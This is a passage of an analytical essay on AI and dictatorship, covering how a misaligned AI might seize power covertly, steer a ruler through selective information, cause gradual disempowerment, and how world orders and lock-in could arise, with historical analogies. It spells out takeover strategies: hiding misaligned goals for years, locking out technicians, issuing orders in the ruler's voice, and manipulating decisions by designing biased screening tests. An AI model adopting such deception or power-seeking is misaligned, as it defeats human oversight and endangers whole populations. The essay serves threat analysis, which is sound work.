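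An online parody, *Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d’État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, challenges this reasoning by applying it to people. It argues that because fear secures loyalty only imprecisely and nobody can fully supervise a large country, dictators must fall, and we should find hardly any in any period of history. In fact there have been many, because imperfect control over agents with their own aims is often good enough. The parody is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an AI's rebellion is certain. But those dictators were managing people of roughly their own intelligence, whom they could imprison and set against one another, and who couldn't copy themselves. Their success is much weaker evidence about an agent to which none of this applies.

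### Seizure

A misaligned AI could take power by force without disobeying any order until the end. Suppose a ruler puts one in charge of the army's supplies. As long as he can easily replace it, disobeying would only lose it the job, so it does the work well. Impressed, he gives it military communications and later the drones. He retires the officers who used to do these jobs, and in time nobody remembers how to do them. The AI gains from disobeying only once it could win a confrontation. It then locks the technicians out of the data centres, cuts off the units still loyal to the ruler and issues orders in his voice.

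The ruler gets little warning because a patient misaligned AI would behave exactly like an aligned one until it took power. If he initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the AI was misaligned, ten years of faultless service should leave his estimate unchanged. The record is stronger evidence of alignment if a misaligned AI would probably have slipped. If it had an even chance of giving itself away in those ten years, a clean record should lower his estimate to about 2.6 per cent.

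This route is difficult because the AI must have long-range goals (Bales called them "broadly scoped"), hide them for years, coordinate its copies and judge correctly when it can win. A less capable system might rebel too early and fail, which would at least warn other rulers.

### Control of what the ruler knows

An AI that decides what the ruler learns may be able to steer his decisions without ever disobeying him. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on two well-known economic models of this kind of influence. In the first, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, someone with private information steers another person's choices by revealing it selectively. In the second, by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, someone who designs an investigation limits which beliefs the other person can reach. An AI that selects the ruler's options and describes the trade-offs between them can do both.

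Suppose a ruler has 100 generals, 20 of whom are plotting against him. He knows the proportion but not the names, and he dismisses any general he considers at least 50 per cent likely to be a plotter. His AI, which aims to reduce the number of generals, designs a screening test that flags all 20 plotters and 20 of the 80 loyal generals. A flagged general is exactly 50 per cent likely to be plotting, so the ruler dismisses all 40, half of whom were loyal. The AI has falsified nothing, and even if the ruler knows how the test works, he is acting sensibly on the only evidence he has.

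A more paranoid ruler does worse. If he dismisses anyone who is 25 per cent likely to be plotting, the AI can use a cruder test that flags 60 loyal generals along with the 20 plotters, leaving him with 20 of his 100 generals. Harari compared manipulating a paranoid autocrat to stealing candy from a baby, and this example supports the comparison, at least when the autocrat has no second source of information.

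Each purge also removes people who could have told the ruler something different. The remaining officials learn to write for the AI, since it decides which reports reach him. A minister who disputes the AI's figures has no independent data to support his case. After some years, the ruler chooses from options the AI drafts and signs the result. He is then a figurehead, though he won't discover this until he wants something the AI hasn't offered.

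Some facts are hard to hide from a ruler, who will notice a lost war and probably empty shops. To steer him, an AI would also have to mislead him consistently in one direction, whereas a merely unreliable AI's errors would not consistently favor any one course. But steering him this way needs no robots and no open revolt, so it could begin with a much weaker AI than seizing power would require.

### Gradual disempowerment

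*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI plots anything and every system does what its operators ask. People would lose influence because the state would no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's need for its citizens protects them more than elections do.

They examine what happens when AI takes over three of the citizens' contributions: tax revenue, armed force, and judgement in applying the law. On the first two, their reasoning resembles Ball's. They add that a government that mistreats its population too badly may lose the protection of soldiers and police, who come from that population, and that AI surveillance might let the state stop a protest before it begins. On the third, officials and judges soften or bend written rules in individual cases. If AI drafted, interpreted and applied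 the law, most of that human discretion would disappear, and the rules might become too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI's help.

The pressures that lead a dictator to replace other people with AI also push him to hand over his own decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe three such pressures. Countries that rely on human judgement in defence or economic planning may fall behind rivals that don't. AI administration is cheaper and can put a new regulation into effect almost instantly. And AI officials don't take bribes, build up independent power bases or object on grounds of conscience, though Kulveit and colleagues say this holds only if somebody has successfully controlled the AI.

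A ruler might hand power to AI in small steps, each reasonable. He lets AI respond to missile warnings because his neighbour does and a human would take too long. He stops overruling the AI's economic plan after doing so twice slowed growth. When he wants to change a law, he has to ask an AI what the existing law means. He sets up a board to supervise these systems, but the board needs AI to understand them. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so after twenty years he can't staff a ministry with humans. He can still legally switch the AI off, but the country would stop working if he did.

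Kulveit and colleagues think nations could reach a point where high-level decisions are "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". There might be no person or single AI in control, because the ruler's systems would be reacting to those of his rivals, as the booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other.

People might not object at first, because crime and petty corruption could fall and public services improve even as human influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In the extreme case, *absolute disempowerment*, the state acts to preserve itself and treats human involvement as a source of delay or a security risk. Such a state would have no obvious reason to exempt a dictator.

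Attempts to correct the problem in one area can worsen it in another. If the state taxes AI profits to support unemployed citizens, it also gains leverage over them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains more power over what they believe. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on competitive pressure, which rulers sometimes resist. North Korea's government has accepted poverty for decades rather than loosen its control, and its nuclear weapons help protect it from the consequences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in this and similar accounts, that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. That assumption is doubtful in a country with many redundant officers and unemployed graduates, where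 a coup or civil war might wreck the power grid long before the process was complete. Kulveit and colleagues explain how disempowerment could happen but don't estimate how quickly, though they suggest ways to measure it, such as tracking the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems.

### One flaw in a hundred commanders

However an AI comes to act against its ruler, copying makes the danger different in kind from ordinary disloyalty. If a ruler has 100 commanders, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, five will be disloyal on average. The chance that at least ten are disloyal is about 2.8 per cent, and the chance that at least 20 are is about one in ten million.

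Suppose a ruler has 100 human commanders, each with a separate 5 per cent chance of being disloyal. On average, five will be disloyal. If he replaces them with 100 copies of one AI model that has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, the average is still five, but either all of the copies are loyal or none is. He therefore has a 5 per cent chance of losing the whole army.

| Commanders | At least 10 disloyal | At least 20 disloyal | At least 50 disloyal |
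|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent people | 2.8% | about 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| Five independent models, 20 copies of each | 23% | 23% | 0.12% |
| 100 copies of one model | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the ruler bought five unrelated models from five suppliers, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one of them, controlling a fifth of his army, was disloyal. The chance of losing most of the army would be only about 0.12 per cent. A ruler concerned mainly with survival may prefer frequent small mutinies to a rare total one.

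The figures for people are too optimistic because human disloyalty is also correlated. Officers tend to join the side they expect to win. If every commander would join a revolt once ten others had, the 2.8 per cent chance of ten traitors would become a 2.8 per cent chance of losing all 100. If five were enough to bring in the rest, the chance would rise to 56 per cent, and the ruler would be much safer with the AI. Rulers try to prevent such cascades by keeping commanders apart and uninformed. That wouldn't help against copies of one model, which could reach the same decision separately. Copies in different situations won't always act alike, though. A ruler who tests one model thoroughly has also, in effect, tested all 100 commanders, which he could never do with people.

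### How a coup could lead to an AI takeover

In the coups Forethought describes, the AI hands power to the humans who planned them. Such a coup could also make it easier for AI to take power itself, during the attempt or afterwards.

A plotter can't ask independent experts to check his AI, because most of them would oppose the plot. He has to trust it just when he gives it the means to overthrow a government. If he wants the AI to be secretly loyal to him, he must train it to deceive auditors, a skill that would be equally useful to a misaligned AI. He may carry out plans he doesn't fully understand. If he wins, he will probably dismiss the officers, judges and inspectors who might have resisted him, and who could also have resisted the AI. A misaligned AI might seek out ambitious people and offer to help them, because each successful plot would leave fewer humans able to interfere with it.

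However, a successful coup also suggests that the AI was well aligned, because it took over a country and then gave it to the person who had asked for it. A coup might also end a reckless race between companies in that country, which would reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

A misaligned AI might also hand power to the ruler, because it could find a human president useful for a few years, for instance in negotiations with foreign governments that would never deal with a machine. In that case, the ruler would learn little from the handover about whether the AI was aligned. A country whose safeguards were too weak to stop a coup may well have neglected the alignment of its AI too. Unless it was far ahead of everyone else, it would also still be racing other countries. It is therefore unclear whether a coup raises or lowers the total risk of AI takeover. Many precautions against coups also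 work against AI takeover, including independent audits and protection against tampering with the models.

### What could keep the ruler in charge

The simplest counterargument is that alignment may work. If engineers can make AI reliably do what the ruler intends, he need not fear that it will seize power or manipulate him. The engineers would have to detect misalignment in systems more capable than themselves before those systems controlled any weapons. The ruler would also have to be sure that the engineers had aligned the AI with him and not with themselves.

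Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because it comes from competition among institutions whose systems may all be following instructions. This argument seems more convincing for citizens than for a dictator. A well-aligned AI could tell him that he was becoming dependent on it and, if he asked, keep human ministries in working order. But he would have to accept slower growth or a weaker army, so even with aligned AI, whether he stayed in control would depend heavily on his rivals.

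Another reply is that different AI systems could check one another. *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who studied organisations in which advocates argue for opposing sides. Each advocate presents information selectively, but competition restrains them because the losing side can appeal. The ruler with 100 generals could use a second AI to defend the accused. If it cleared the 20 loyal generals whom the first AI had flagged, he would dismiss only the plotters.

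For this to work, the systems must fail independently. A 2 per cent chance of one flaw common to all five models in the table would make the loss of most of the army about 17 times as likely. Models from different companies could share such a flaw if they were trained on similar data. The systems must also compete rather than collude, and two misaligned AIs might both do better by dividing the country between them. Finally, somebody has to judge the AIs' argument, and a ruler who can't follow it would need a third AI to judge it for him. He may also dislike the arrangement because an AI strong enough to restrain the first one could also usurp him.

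The autocrat can also refuse to delegate, as Harari advises. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) helps to explain why he might delegate anyway. Delegating to a highly capable but somewhat misaligned agent can be rational if the agent's abilities open up better opportunities than the principal would have alone. Suppose a dictator has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next decade with human subordinates. Loyal AI would raise this to 95 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is disloyal, in which case he is certain to fall. His overall chance with AI is 85.5 per cent, so he should accept, though a ruler who already had a 90 per cent chance without it should refuse.

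On these figures, the dictators in the weakest position have the most reason to trust AI with their armies. The calculation also leaves out the risk to everyone else. If the AI is disloyal, the dictator loses an office he might have lost anyway, but his subjects may have to live under a ruler that no later coup can remove.

The ruler could let AI collect taxes but keep human officers in charge of weapons. Those officers could switch the AI off, but they could also overthrow him, and he would have to pay them every year while rivals who had replaced their officers with AI saved the money. His successors would face the same temptation, and one of them might decide that the AI had behaved well for long enough to be trusted with the weapons.

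## How one world order could arise from AI, and whether it would last

A ruler who kept control of his AI would still have foreign rivals, who could invade his country, overtake its economy or shelter his opponents. An order that covered the whole world would have no such rivals, so it could be much harder to end.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which the agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each meet this definition. A world government would not meet it if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. A singleton does not have to be oppressive. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions so discreetly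 that people hardly notice it.

He thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. But the trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about three ways the race for superintelligence could end, according to The Information, a technology news outlet that relied on people familiar with the meeting.

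Altman seemed to prefer an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026). It would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power. His "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the leading AI companies into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer builds AI that improves itself and grows rich enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência artificial* interprets this as cutting rivals off from computing power, not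 necessarily destroying chips. Altman said of this plan, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which of the three paths to support.

None of the three would automatically produce a singleton. An inspectorate would not be one if it could not overrule Washington or Beijing. Nor would a company that had cut off its competitors' supply of chips but still obeyed its own government because the government had an army. The merged organisation might come closer, because whoever controlled it would control all the best systems. As reported, Altman's list also leaves out the case in which the AI itself ends up in charge.

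### A decisive lead

The quickest route to a singleton is for one state or company to get so far ahead that nobody can resist it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that this will happen the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine's supporters expect AI to take over AI research, turning a small lead into a large one. They expect the leader to then use its AI to develop weapons, disarm its rivals easily and stop them from building similar systems.

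Suppose two companies are three months apart, and each progresses ten times as fast once AI does its research. By the time the second company reaches that point, the first has made as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. If both then continue at the same speed, the second will still reach any given level of capability only three months after the first. The leader therefore has to turn its advantage into control of its rivals within three months, or find a way to accelerate further.

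Whether it could do so depends on the weapons. Amadori and colleagues list drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and defences against nuclear missiles. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. But someone would have to build those factories, and no general could be sure that a missile shield worked until an enemy had fired at it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but progress would be slower in fields that need expensive or long experiments. A lead in research may therefore give a much smaller military advantage than the same lead in finished weapons.

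*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. It recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for anyone to gain a decisive lead, though it assumes the democracies would not merge their projects or hand them to one leader.

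Some supporters of a democratic lead hope to avoid conquest. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States, once it was clearly winning, offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. But the United States could still withdraw the offer. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a state that won the race would remain stable at home. A democracy that won could, for example, lose power to whoever commanded its AI.

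### An authority that states agree on

States might also create a common authority because they fear the alternative. Bostrom thinks support for one could grow slowly, or quickly after a catastrophe, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations did after the two world wars.

The authority would have to know who was breaking the rules. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba explain why this is easier for some technologies than others. Nuclear bombs require large plants that are hard to hide, and the IAEA could inspect more than a thousand nuclear facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a sophisticated bioweapons programme long after the convention was signed. Training the strongest AI currently resembles the nuclear case because it takes huge data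 centres. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, which is closer to the biological case.

Even companies in one country find it hard to agree. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but Inc. Russia reports that they have not settled the main questions. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the market leaders from competition. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly complained that few proposals for an AI "speed limit" were workable, and told staff that the company could not risk falling behind. A government may reason the same way about its rivals.

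Rapid progress would also leave less time to negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the talks, believed that the US would have taken a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

If states created an authority strong enough to enforce its rules on everyone, it could later become a tyranny. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people could not escape a bad world government by emigrating. This objection is much stronger against an agency that commands armies than against one that inspects data centres, though states might respond to each evasion by giving the inspectors more power.

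### An AI that outgrows every state

An AI takeover would produce a singleton if the AI also overcame every other power. Amadori and colleagues use the term "extinction doctrine" for the expectation that humanity will lose control, and probably perish or remain powerless. Its supporters largely agree with the dominance camp about how fast AI will improve, but disagree about whether the winner of the race could control the AI it had built.

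Overcoming everyone else might be easier for an AI than for a human conqueror. A company could sell the same model to fifty foreign ministries, while no government could place loyal officials in all of them. If the copies shared an aim and cooperated to achieve it, one agency would effectively run fifty countries that still had separate flags and presidents. Bostrom similarly treats many individuals or cultures as a single agency if they have adopted the same basic values.

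But the United States and China are unlikely to buy military AI from each other, and copies of one model don't necessarily cooperate when their users have opposing aims. Several AI systems with different aims could take over different countries and then compete, as human rulers do, or divide the world by treaty. Humans would then have lost control without a singleton forming.

Amadori and colleagues describe a third view, the "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many jobs without enabling anyone to defeat all opponents. If this view is right, rival powers will remain, and AI will at most help individual dictators.

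### Deterrence and sabotage

A state that expected to lose the race to superintelligence might try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the AI, causing a disaster that might kill them too. They could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, bomb its data centres. A state that expected this response would have much less reason to try.

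Whether a threat of sabotage is credible depends on how the government making it weighs war against subordination. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 60 per cent chance of leaving it permanently subordinate. Sabotage would cut this to 20 per cent but carry a 25 per cent chance of war, so it is worthwhile only if the government considers war less than 1.6 times as bad as subordination. If the rival has hidden most of the project, the government may put the danger at only 10 per cent. Sabotage that halved this danger, with the same risk of war, would be worthwhile only if the government considered war less than a fifth as bad as subordination. Deterrence therefore works best against large, visible projects, which gives each state a reason to conceal its own.

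It is also hard to tell when an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance. Governments might act too late because each step looked small, or too early because of a false alarm.

An AI planning its own takeover would be harder to deter than a government. Its owner might not know of the plan, and so would have no reason to stop. Foreign intelligence services would see an ordinary company. By the time foreign governments noticed, the AI might be running in their own data centres, which they would be reluctant to bomb. Sabotage could still work against an AI that depended on a few known sites.

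### Why tyrannies have ended

If someone established a world tyranny, it might still fall in the ways that earlier tyrannies did. The economist Bryan Caplan examined how totalitarian regimes ended in "The Totalitarian Threat", another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic. He defines these as regimes that try to remake human nature, such as Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Maoist China, unlike ordinary authoritarian governments, which have historically been durable. He concludes that totalitarian rule could have lasted much longer than it did, though he admits that he has few cases and that the whole Soviet bloc counts as one.

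**Death and succession.** Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors changed course. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Caplan thinks hardliners could have prevented much of this. Mao could have had Deng killed, and the Politburo could have refused to consider any reformer in 1985, when it chose Gorbachev.

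AI might give a ruler better options, such as medicine that greatly extended his life or a way to screen possible heirs for signs of doubt. Neither is reliable, since longer-lived rulers can still have accidents and an heir can change his mind after he takes over. An heir who will inherit an obedient army also has a reason to remove the ruler early. The ruler could instead order the AI to enforce his wishes forever. If no living person could then correct or replace the AI, the human dictatorship would have become rule by an AI with the dead ruler's aims. An AI that ruled in its own right would need no heir, because it could run from backup copies.

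A ruler who had replaced most of his coalition with AI would face less risk of a split among the elite, because few people would be left in it. In an order run by AI, the nearest equivalent would be a split among copies of the AI that had learned different things. Identical copies would be less likely to split but more likely to fail together.

**Revolt.** Popular anger was already a weak threat to the worst regimes. Caplan notes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that it loosened when conditions were comparatively good. Robot police and constant surveillance would make revolt even harder, whether they served a dictator or an AI.

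**Foreign defeat.** The Nazis fell only because they lost a war. Caplan sees every reason to think Hitler could have ruled for life with the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted. Good AI advice might stop a dictator from starting a war he would lose, but it can't remove a stronger enemy. A world order has no foreign enemy, which protects an AI ruler as much as a human one.

**Economic failure.** Caplan thinks economic failure mattered mainly because people could compare their country with others. Officials who travelled abroad saw that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by shutting out the world, as Albania and North Korea did, but it then fell behind countries that kept learning from one another. A world state would not face this dilemma because, even if it stagnated, there would be no other country to overtake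 it.

Advanced AI might weaken the dilemma even without a world state. A closed country whose AI could do its own research would need foreign ideas less, so it could isolate its officials without falling as far behind. It would still need chips and might start with worse AI than its rivals. In a world state run by an AI, comparison would matter even less, because the state would not collapse if human officials lost faith in it.

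In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, though he called this guesswork. He also warned that people who want world government as a remedy for other catastrophes could easily bring about this one. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, notes that the path "involves multiple unlikely steps", since a regime must first dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. If three steps were necessary and each had a 37 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three happening would be about 5 per cent.

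### Storing an aim for a million years

Tyrannies have changed mainly because new people with different aims came to run them. If AI could keep a regime's aims fixed, the regime might last far longer than any in history. *What is lock-in?* quotes the physicist Jess Riedel, who defines locked-in values as unchanging values held by a singleton created by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board.

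Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century could settle the very long-term future, but he treated lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. Riedel then wrote one with Carl Shulman and Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of Forethought's study of coups.

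In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could preserve a detailed set of aims and pursue them competently for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume that AGI is possible, that its builders can align it, and that the world's main economic and military powers back the institution or can't resist it.

Part of their argument is that people forget and texts acquire copying mistakes, but a computer can store several copies of a file, compare them regularly and repair any that disagree with the majority. Suppose a set of aims takes up a billion bits (the ones and zeros of a computer file), each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, and the computer compares the copies once a year.

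| Copies | Result after a million years |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 430 million wrong bits |
| 3 | About 3,000 wrong bits |
| 5 | A 1 per cent chance of any wrong bit |
| 7 | About a 1 in 29 million chance of any wrong bit |

People can preserve every word of a constitution and still reinterpret it, so storing an institution's aims perfectly doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep following them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could also keep copies of the original AI and restart one whenever it suspects that its current systems have drifted. The restarted copy could then judge whether those systems were still doing what its makers wanted.

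### What could still break the order

The restarted AI would know nothing of what had happened since its makers stored it, so the current systems would have to explain the world to it. If their aims had drifted, they could mislead it, just as an AI could mislead a dictator. The institution would do better to check its systems often, while the originals could still understand what they were judging. It would also have to restrict how the systems learn, allowing enough change for them to deal with new problems but not so much that they might acquire new aims.

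The figures in the table also assume that errors in the copies are independent. Seven copies protect against random damage, but they would not help if a saboteur altered all seven at once or if every copy contained the same mistake from the start, such as a ruler's badly specified aims.

Drift of this kind would threaten both a human's AI and an AI ruler, but an AI ruler would have a stronger reason to prevent it. An AI that wants a particular future should expect to get less of what it wants if its successors have different goals. A human dictator might not try to make his aims permanent, because he may want to be free to change his mind. If he keeps that freedom, the order's stability depends on how stable his aims are.

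Unforeseen shocks are harder to assess. An order with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average annual risk of about one in 1.4 million. Nobody could infer from a century of calm that the risk was that low. A solar storm or an unexpected weapon might cause a collapse. A pandemic would threaten a human elite directly, but an AI could survive one if machines kept the power stations running.

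Tyrannies have also been bad at noticing danger. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that subordinates in such regimes are afraid to deliver bad news. An AI adviser without that fear might warn a ruler more honestly, if nobody had trained it to please him. An AI ruler would avoid this problem, but with no independent institutions or rival states to learn from, it might never discover that one of its basic assumptions was wrong.

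The order could protect itself against local disasters by spreading into space, but distance would make its colonies harder to control. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so a colony there would have to govern itself. A human governor might declare independence, and if the colony were strong enough to resist, the order would no longer be a singleton. An AI could instead send copies of itself, which would start with its aims. But it would have to trust the copies to correct their own drift, and news of a rebellion would take more than four years to reach it.

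## History: rulers displaced by their servants and elites displaced by technology

Rulers have always had to delegate, and guards, generals and household officials have often taken power from the people they served. Some elites have also lost power because of new technology, without anyone plotting against them. Both kinds of history are relevant to what AI might do to a dictator, but only as analogies.

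### How authoritarian leaders have lost power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least one day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He excluded interim leaders and anyone who died naturally or left through a regular process such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

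| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers take part. His count therefore includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as well as military takeovers. Insiders are still by far the biggest threat even if we exclude leaders who lasted less than a year.

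The 68 per cent is a share of forced exits, so it excludes rulers who died naturally in office and doesn't measure how likely insiders are to overthrow any particular dictator. The share is smaller among all exits. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) cites a dataset in which coups removed a third of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, and nonviolent mass protests removed 7 per cent.

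Revolts have also become more common over time relative to coups by insiders. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of all autocrats who lost office did so through a military coup, but in the last decade of the data fewer than 10 per cent did. The share who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 per cent, and reached a quarter in 2010–2012, the years of the Arab Spring. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the decline in coups partly to a fall in the number of military regimes and partly to Western governments suspending aid after coups. They think social media made revolts easier to organise.

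Neither trend has clearly continued. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, using data from Powell and Thyne, who have since tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups worldwide from 1945 to early 2026, but this total includes coups against democracies, so it can't be used to update Svolik's percentages.

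Mass protests seem to have become less dangerous to rulers. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time*, studied mass mobilisation from 1900 to 2019. For most of the twentieth century, leaders who faced it were more likely to lose office. After 2010 they no longer detected this link, even though protests remained frequent.

It is often hard to tell whether insiders or crowds brought a ruler down. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protests threaten a leader directly, because people stop cooperating, and indirectly, because his allies become more likely to defect. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, resigned in October 1989 after his colleagues pressed him to go, though he gave poor health as the reason. They feared that his hard line against the protesters would bring them all down.

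Croissant and colleagues examined 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which the police could not contain mostly peaceful protests and the dictator turned to the army. In 21 of them, the army abandoned him or staged a coup, and in 19 of those he lost power within a year. In the other 19 crises, the army used large-scale violence against the protesters, but the ruler still fell in 12, most often because of pressure from inside his own coalition. Obedient robot soldiers would not have changed sides, but a ruler who automated only his army would still be vulnerable to the politicians and officials around him.

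A few dictators have become too powerful for their allies to remove, even without the help of machines. Svolik argues that allies can restrain a dictator only by threatening to remove him, and because a rebellion might fail, they hesitate when he takes a little more power than they agreed to. If he gets away with this several times, they become too weak to stop him. Among the dictators who reached this position, Stalin died of a stroke, Fidel Castro retired after half a century in power, a foreign invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi. Svolik expects such personal rule to be rare because the dictator has to win several confrontations first. AI that obeyed him might let him skip most of these confrontations.

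These figures concern leaders, but a regime can outlive its leader or end while he is still in office. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) collected data on more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, including democracies. They define a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine who leads and who stays in power. Regimes most often ended through coups or through transformations that the incumbents guided, such as a junta setting up one-party rule. A handover to AI would be a transformation of this second kind, so it would have some precedent.

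### Four groups of servants who took power

The Roman emperors whom Harari cites as a warning to dictators kept a permanent armed guard, the Praetorians. To keep the guard from becoming too strong, its founder, Augustus, stationed only three of its nine cohorts in Rome and later divided the command between two prefects. Under his successor Tiberius, the prefect Sejanus held the command alone and brought the cohorts together in one camp at the edge of the city. Tiberius then moved to Capri, and much of what he knew about Rome reached him through Sejanus. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius learned of the danger from Sejanus through his sister-in-law Antonia. He secretly gave the command to another officer, and Sejanus was dead before the end of AD 31.

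Officers of the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Caligula in AD 41, and the guardsmen made his uncle Claudius emperor. Claudius paid each of them 15,000 sesterces, several years' wages. In 193 the guard killed another emperor, Pertinax, and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won by promising each man 25,000 sesterces. He ruled for nine weeks, until Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the frontier legions and dismissed the guard.

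The Praetorians controlled access to the emperor. He had few other soldiers in the city, so he couldn't safely test their loyalty, let alone resist them. They removed emperors rather than keeping them as figureheads, but they never governed the empire themselves, because they needed an emperor to pay them and could not have defeated the legions.

Egypt's sultans used slave soldiers, called mamluks, because they thought them more reliable than other troops. A mamluk was typically a boy from the steppes north of the Black Sea, whose owner converted him to Islam, trained him and later freed him. He had no family or land in Egypt, so his owner expected him to be loyal to nobody else. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built a large regiment of mamluks in the 1240s. He died in November 1249, while French crusaders were invading the country, and his widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death and issued orders in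 his name. The mamluks helped defeat the crusaders, but al-Salih's son and heir, Turanshah, favoured his own followers over them, and they killed him in May 1250. They briefly kept a child of the old dynasty as nominal co-ruler, and mamluks then ruled Egypt in their own right until 1517.

The mamluks were the best troops in the country, and Turanshah could not check in advance whether they would be as loyal to him as they had been to his father. If a dictator's AI army obeyed only him, it might obey nobody once his heir took over.

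In the Frankish kingdom, which covered most of modern France and part of Germany, kings lost power much more slowly. The mayor of the palace originally managed the royal household. The job gave him influence over the royal estates and, because Frankish kings rewarded their followers with land, over who was rewarded. Mayors also came to lead the army. Several kings in the seventh century inherited the throne as children, too young to check who was receiving their land or what those people had promised in return.

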